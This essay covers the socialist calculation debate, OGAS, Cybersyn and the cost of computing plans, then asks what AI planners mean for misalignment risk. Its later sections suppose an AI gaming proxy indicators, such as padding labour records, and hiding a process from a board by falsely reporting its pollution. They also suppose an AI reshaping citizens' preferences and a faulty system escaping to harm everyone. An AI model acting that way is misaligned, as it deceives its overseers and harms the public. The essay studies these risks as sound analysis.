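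### Mises, Hayek and Lange

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Suppose a ministry can build a railway either through a mountain, which takes more steel and labour, or around it, which burns more coal every year. To find the cheaper route, it has to add up steel, labour and coal in a common unit. In a market that unit is money, and prices come from owners who bid against each other. If the state owns all the steel and coal, nobody bids for them, and the ministry has no meaningful prices to add up.

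Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, shifted the argument to knowledge. A foreman knows that a machine jams in damp weather, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. No ministry could gather all this knowledge, partly because people can't write much of it down. Hayek used tin to show how prices help. If a tin mine closes, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

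The Polish economist Oskar Lange had replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that the market was an outdated calculating device and that trial and error was no longer necessary, because a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second.

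Austrian school economists think this misses the point. Joseph Kane, in a policy essay for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that competition discovers the information a planner would need, so no network could collect it without competition. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) describes how the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela address the same claim about newer technology.

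Defenders of planning can point out that giant retailers already plan the movement of millions of goods by computer, with no internal market. But retailers can look up what steel or lorry drivers cost outside the company, which a planner in charge of the whole economy could not do.

The debate is about whether planning would be efficient, but its outcome also affects misalignment risk. If Mises and Hayek were right, a computer planner would mostly be clumsy. The risk is greater if they were wrong, because a planner that could run an economy well could pursue a wrong goal equally well.

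### OGAS and Cybersyn

In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, known by its Russian acronym, OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to up to 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, over existing telephone lines. Glushkov also wanted the network to handle payments electronically and eventually replace money. He estimated that without computers the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

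He estimated the cost at at least 100 billion roubles and promised savings of five times that over 15 years. On 1 October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused to fund the network. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry because a rival body, the Central Statistical Administration, would have run it. Other leaders feared that the party would lose control of the economy. A party congress in 1971 approved only local systems.

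Chile built something much smaller. Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised many companies and in 1971 asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run them. Project Cybersyn had four parts:

- a network of telex machines, which sent factories' figures to Santiago
- software that compared the figures with their normal range and raised an alert
- a simulator for trying out economic policies
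- an operations room, where officials could look at the results and discuss them

Beer wanted factories to solve their own problems, so an alert went to a higher level only if the level below had not dealt with it in time. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network, the only part of the system in regular use, to keep essential goods moving with only about 200 trucks. Engineers had fully modelled only about 20 factories when the army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. The soldiers destroyed the operations room.

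Officials underfunded Glushkov's project and a coup ended Cybersyn, so neither tested whether a computer can run an economy. Glushkov wanted a system that could direct the economy, while Cybersyn's software only warned people when something was out of range. Warning software can miss a problem that nobody measures, but it doesn't search for ways to maximize a number, so leaving something out of its measurements does less harm than leaving it out of an optimizer's objective.

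### Whether a computer could find the plan

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, proposed a fully computer-planned economy in their 1993 book *Towards a New Socialism*, partly inspired by Cybersyn. Workers would receive a token for each hour worked. Each product's label would show the hours of labour needed to make it, including those spent on its materials. Shops would set prices so that goods sold out, and planners would compare each price with the labour on the label. If a coat that took 10 hours to make sold out at 13 tokens, they would make more coats. Voters would settle large questions such as how much to invest. *Socialist Fantasies*, a hostile essay published by Econlib, concedes that the argument for planning by computer deserves a serious answer.

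The planning calculation itself may be too large to carry out. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, discusses linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for finding the plan that gets the most out of limited resources. With the best methods Shalizi knew, the computing time grows roughly as *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, so a plan with a thousand times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long to compute.

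The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan that many in one second. But the plan must also specify where each product goes, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. On that assumption, planning for only 1,000 locations would take about 1,000 years. Having the planners set only the best prices and let people trade would not help, because finding those prices is as hard as finding the plan. Mathematicians have since found methods that scale better in theory.

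Cockshott and Cottrell answer that most products use only a few others as inputs. If 10 million products each need 100 inputs, one pass through the table of inputs takes a billion multiplications, and a few dozen passes would give a good answer within minutes on an ordinary computer. But this calculation only finds how much of each product the economy needs if every product has one fixed recipe. Shalizi's problem is harder because it also requires choosing the best recipes.

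Planners could save time by splitting the problem into parts and ignoring most of the connections between them. Shalizi points out that each part would then look much like a firm, though a state or a cooperative could own it.

### An objective that leaves something out

Even with unlimited computing power, a planner would first have to choose a quantity to maximise. As Shalizi explains, this means deciding how many bedsheets are worth giving up for another lab coat.

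A small example shows how much depends on this choice. A planner has 100 hours of labour and two ways to use them. Process A makes 3 units an hour and causes 2 units of pollution. Process B makes 2 units an hour and causes none. If the planner spends *a* hours on A and *b* hours on B, then

*output = 3a + 2b, pollution = 2a, a + b = 100*

| What the planner is told | Hours on A | Hours on B | Output | Pollution |
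|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise output | 100 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Maximise output, with pollution of at most 50 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 50 |
| Maximise output minus 0.4 for each unit of pollution | 100 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Maximise output minus 0.6 for each unit of pollution | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

With the cap, each extra unit of permitted pollution would let the planner move half an hour from B to A and gain half a unit of output. Economists call that half unit the shadow price of the cap. The last two rows replace the cap with a price on pollution. Just below the shadow price, the planner chooses all of A, and just above it, all of B, so a small error in the price changes the whole plan. An error in the cap has a smaller effect. Setting it at 60 instead of 50 would raise output to 230.

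Suppose engineers find process C, which each hour makes 4 units without pollution but drains 10 cubic metres of groundwater that nobody has thought to count. The planner puts all 100 hours into C. Output reaches 400 units, pollution falls to zero, and 1,000 cubic metres of groundwater are used up. A less thorough planner might have missed C and left the groundwater alone. The planner drains the water because it is good at its task, and the better it searches for new processes, the more likely it is to find one that uses up something uncounted.

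A company that paid nothing for groundwater would also choose C, so the fault isn't unique to planning. A government could correct the company with a charge and the planner with another line in the program. Either correction depends on honest figures. If the managers of process A reported half its true pollution, the planner would think the cap of 50 allowed 50 hours of A. It would get the 250 units of output it expected, but 100 units of pollution instead of 50. Shalizi says mathematics has no good remedy for lies, and Soviet managers falsified the figures they gave to much less sophisticated planners.

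A program of this kind does nothing to preserve its objective. It produces a plan and stops, so if the wells run dry, someone can add a limit on water use and run it again.

### Several criteria instead of one

Aaron Benanav of Cornell University thinks it is a mistake to give an economy a single measure of success, whether profit or total output. In *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish edition of a *New Left Review* essay, Benanav (2025) argues that goals such as good work, housing and ecological balance cannot be converted into one number. A computer can discard any plan that is worse than another in every respect. In the essay's example, a plan that makes 210 units with 60 of pollution is worse on both counts than one that makes 225 with 50. But no formula can choose between 225 units with 50 of pollution and 200 with none, so people have to choose, and they will disagree.

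Benanav's proposed economy would keep markets, but firms would not gain power by selling more. People would receive credits, including a basic income, which they could spend only on their own consumption. Firms would use a separate currency, points, which they could not save, reinvest or turn into income. Elected Investment Boards of workers, consumers, community members and experts would decide which large projects to fund. For example, a school could pay to try existing AI tools from its ordinary budget, but a new system costing 20 to 30 million points out of a yearly education fund of 100 million would need a board's approval.

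The boards would consult the Data Matrix, a public record of the economy with forecasts of each choice's effects. In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav stresses that it would inform decisions, not make them. Citizens could petition to add an indicator, so someone who had noticed the falling groundwater would have a regular way to get it counted.

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objected, in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, that people do not have settled values to apply to AI, because using it changes what they value. Nobody voted to make chatting with bots part of everyday life, or decided beforehand what it should mean for teaching or friendship. If a board ordered AI to be fair and good for well-being, Morozov thinks, the result would still feel like something designed without the public's involvement. He would rather see cities, cooperatives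 and artists try many kinds of AI, with substantial funding.

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov quotes the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who held that a market "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". On this view, people discover what they want by trying things out, so even an all-knowing, benevolent planner could not aim at goals that nobody has thought of yet. Benanav answers that having a child or moving abroad also changes what people value, and they still have to choose. Chips, electricity and engineers are scarce, so somebody must decide which of Morozov's experiments get them. Morozov's further reply is about legitimacy.

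Benanav's argument about resources is stronger than Morozov's, since a city's AI project has to get its computers from somewhere. But Morozov has found a weakness in any fixed list of criteria, even one that a parliament revises every year.

### A planner with goals of its own

Both writers ask who should direct AI and what it does to people. They assume it can be directed, and neither considers an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Benanav described AI agents as repeatedly announced but not delivered, a description that the attack on Hugging Face has made out of date.

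Using several criteria does not solve the problem of unintended goals, because an AI trained to meet five indicators has five proxies to exploit instead of one. Cockshott and Cottrell's rule for coats could also be exploited. If a capable AI system learned to close the gap between a price of 13 tokens and a labour content of 10 hours, it could do so by ordering more coats, or by adding three hours to the labour record without producing any more coats.

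Letting people make the final choice helps, but less than it appears to. Benanav's earlier essay *How to Make a Pencil*, on ZNetwork, divides the work between algorithms, which remove irrelevant or duplicate options, and people, who choose among the rest. Suppose an AI system prepares the options for an Investment Board and, through some fault in its training, favours process A. If it falsely reported that process B polluted as much as A, B would look worse on output and no better on pollution, so the system would discard it and leave the board with only A to vote for.

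Benanav's open data would be a safeguard because anyone could run a rival forecast, and a group with its own instruments could measure the smoke from process B. A secret computer run by a ministry or a company would not allow such checks. But the safeguard works only if the rival forecasters don't rely on the same AI model, and if someone actually does the checking.

Morozov's argument also becomes more serious when the planner is a capable AI. If talking to machines changes people's wishes, an AI system judged by how well it satisfies citizens could score well by changing what they ask for. Flattering chatbots already do something a little like this, since people prefer answers that confirm what they think. A board would have trouble detecting this, because its members would be talking to the system too.

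### One large error or many small ones

Suppose each AI system has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden fault, and 100 firms of equal size make everything people need. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that faults in different systems are independent.

| Who runs the economy's AI | Chance that every firm fails | Chance that at least one firm fails |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, with one system | 5% | 5% |
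| 100 firms, each with its own system | Practically zero | 99.4% |
| 100 firms, sharing three suppliers' systems | 0.01% | 14% |

On average, 5 percent of the economy fails in each case. If a faulty system ruins only the firm that uses it, the 100 separate systems are by far the safest, because other firms can make up the shortage. If one faulty system could escape and harm everyone, the 100 systems are the most dangerous and the single planner is the safest. Economists who worry about planning usually have the first kind of harm in mind, while researchers who worry about loss of control mostly have the second.

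Real markets are closer to the last row than to the middle one, since a few companies supply most of the strongest models. These models' faults are probably not independent either, as Anthropic's office tests suggested. The more the systems have in common, the closer a market's chance of everything failing together gets to that of a single planner, but nobody in a market has the authority to change all the systems.

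A single planner could be corrected everywhere at once, but its faults would be harder to notice because, unlike a failing firm, it couldn't be compared with others in the same economy. Even if officials suspected a fault, they would hesitate to switch the planner off because that might stop food deliveries. Like the single controller in Pinter's model, the planner would also still pursue its own proxy scores.

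### When the economy no longer needs workers

A market can also go wrong without any system failing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well mostly because they depend on people. People steer society deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have the money, which they earn because companies need their work.

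If AI did the work more cheaply, competition would push companies to replace their staff, wages would shrink as a share of income, and firms would sell less to households. Governments would also need their people less, which is the danger Carvalho describes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI to oil-funded countries that can ignore their people.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, people remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse one, people cannot afford basic goods even though the economy is rich, as in Pueyo's thought experiment. Neither argument depends on any AI system being misaligned, but Kulveit and colleagues apply theirs to states and culture as well as firms.

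The argument is hard to test because no society has ever managed without human labour. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenues, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it.

Planning would remove one of the causes, because a planner can keep people in work or pay them without fearing that a cheaper rival at home will take over. Benanav's version would also stop firms from growing rich without customers. Only people would receive credits, firms making consumer goods would get points according to what people spent, and no firm could hoard its surplus. If the rules held, production would follow what people bought even if nobody had a job.

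The rules would have to hold even after people lost the leverage they now have because their work is needed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to share out the wealth from AI only shifts the burden onto the state, which then has economic power over everyone. A planned economy is the extreme case. If AI had replaced workers under Glushkov's scheme, a government that no longer needed them would have controlled every payment they made. In Benanav's scheme, workers elect members of the Investment Boards, but a strike would threaten nobody if machines could do the strikers' work. Citizens would have little power beyond their votes, and officials who relied on AI for advice might not understand what they were deciding.

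A country that planned its economy would still have rivals, as it would under Pueyo's and O'Neill's reforms. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to hand over defence, administration and economic policy to AI because they fear falling behind. A planned economy could keep human soldiers and officials and accept being slower, but a hostile neighbour with an automated army would give it a strong reason to replace them.
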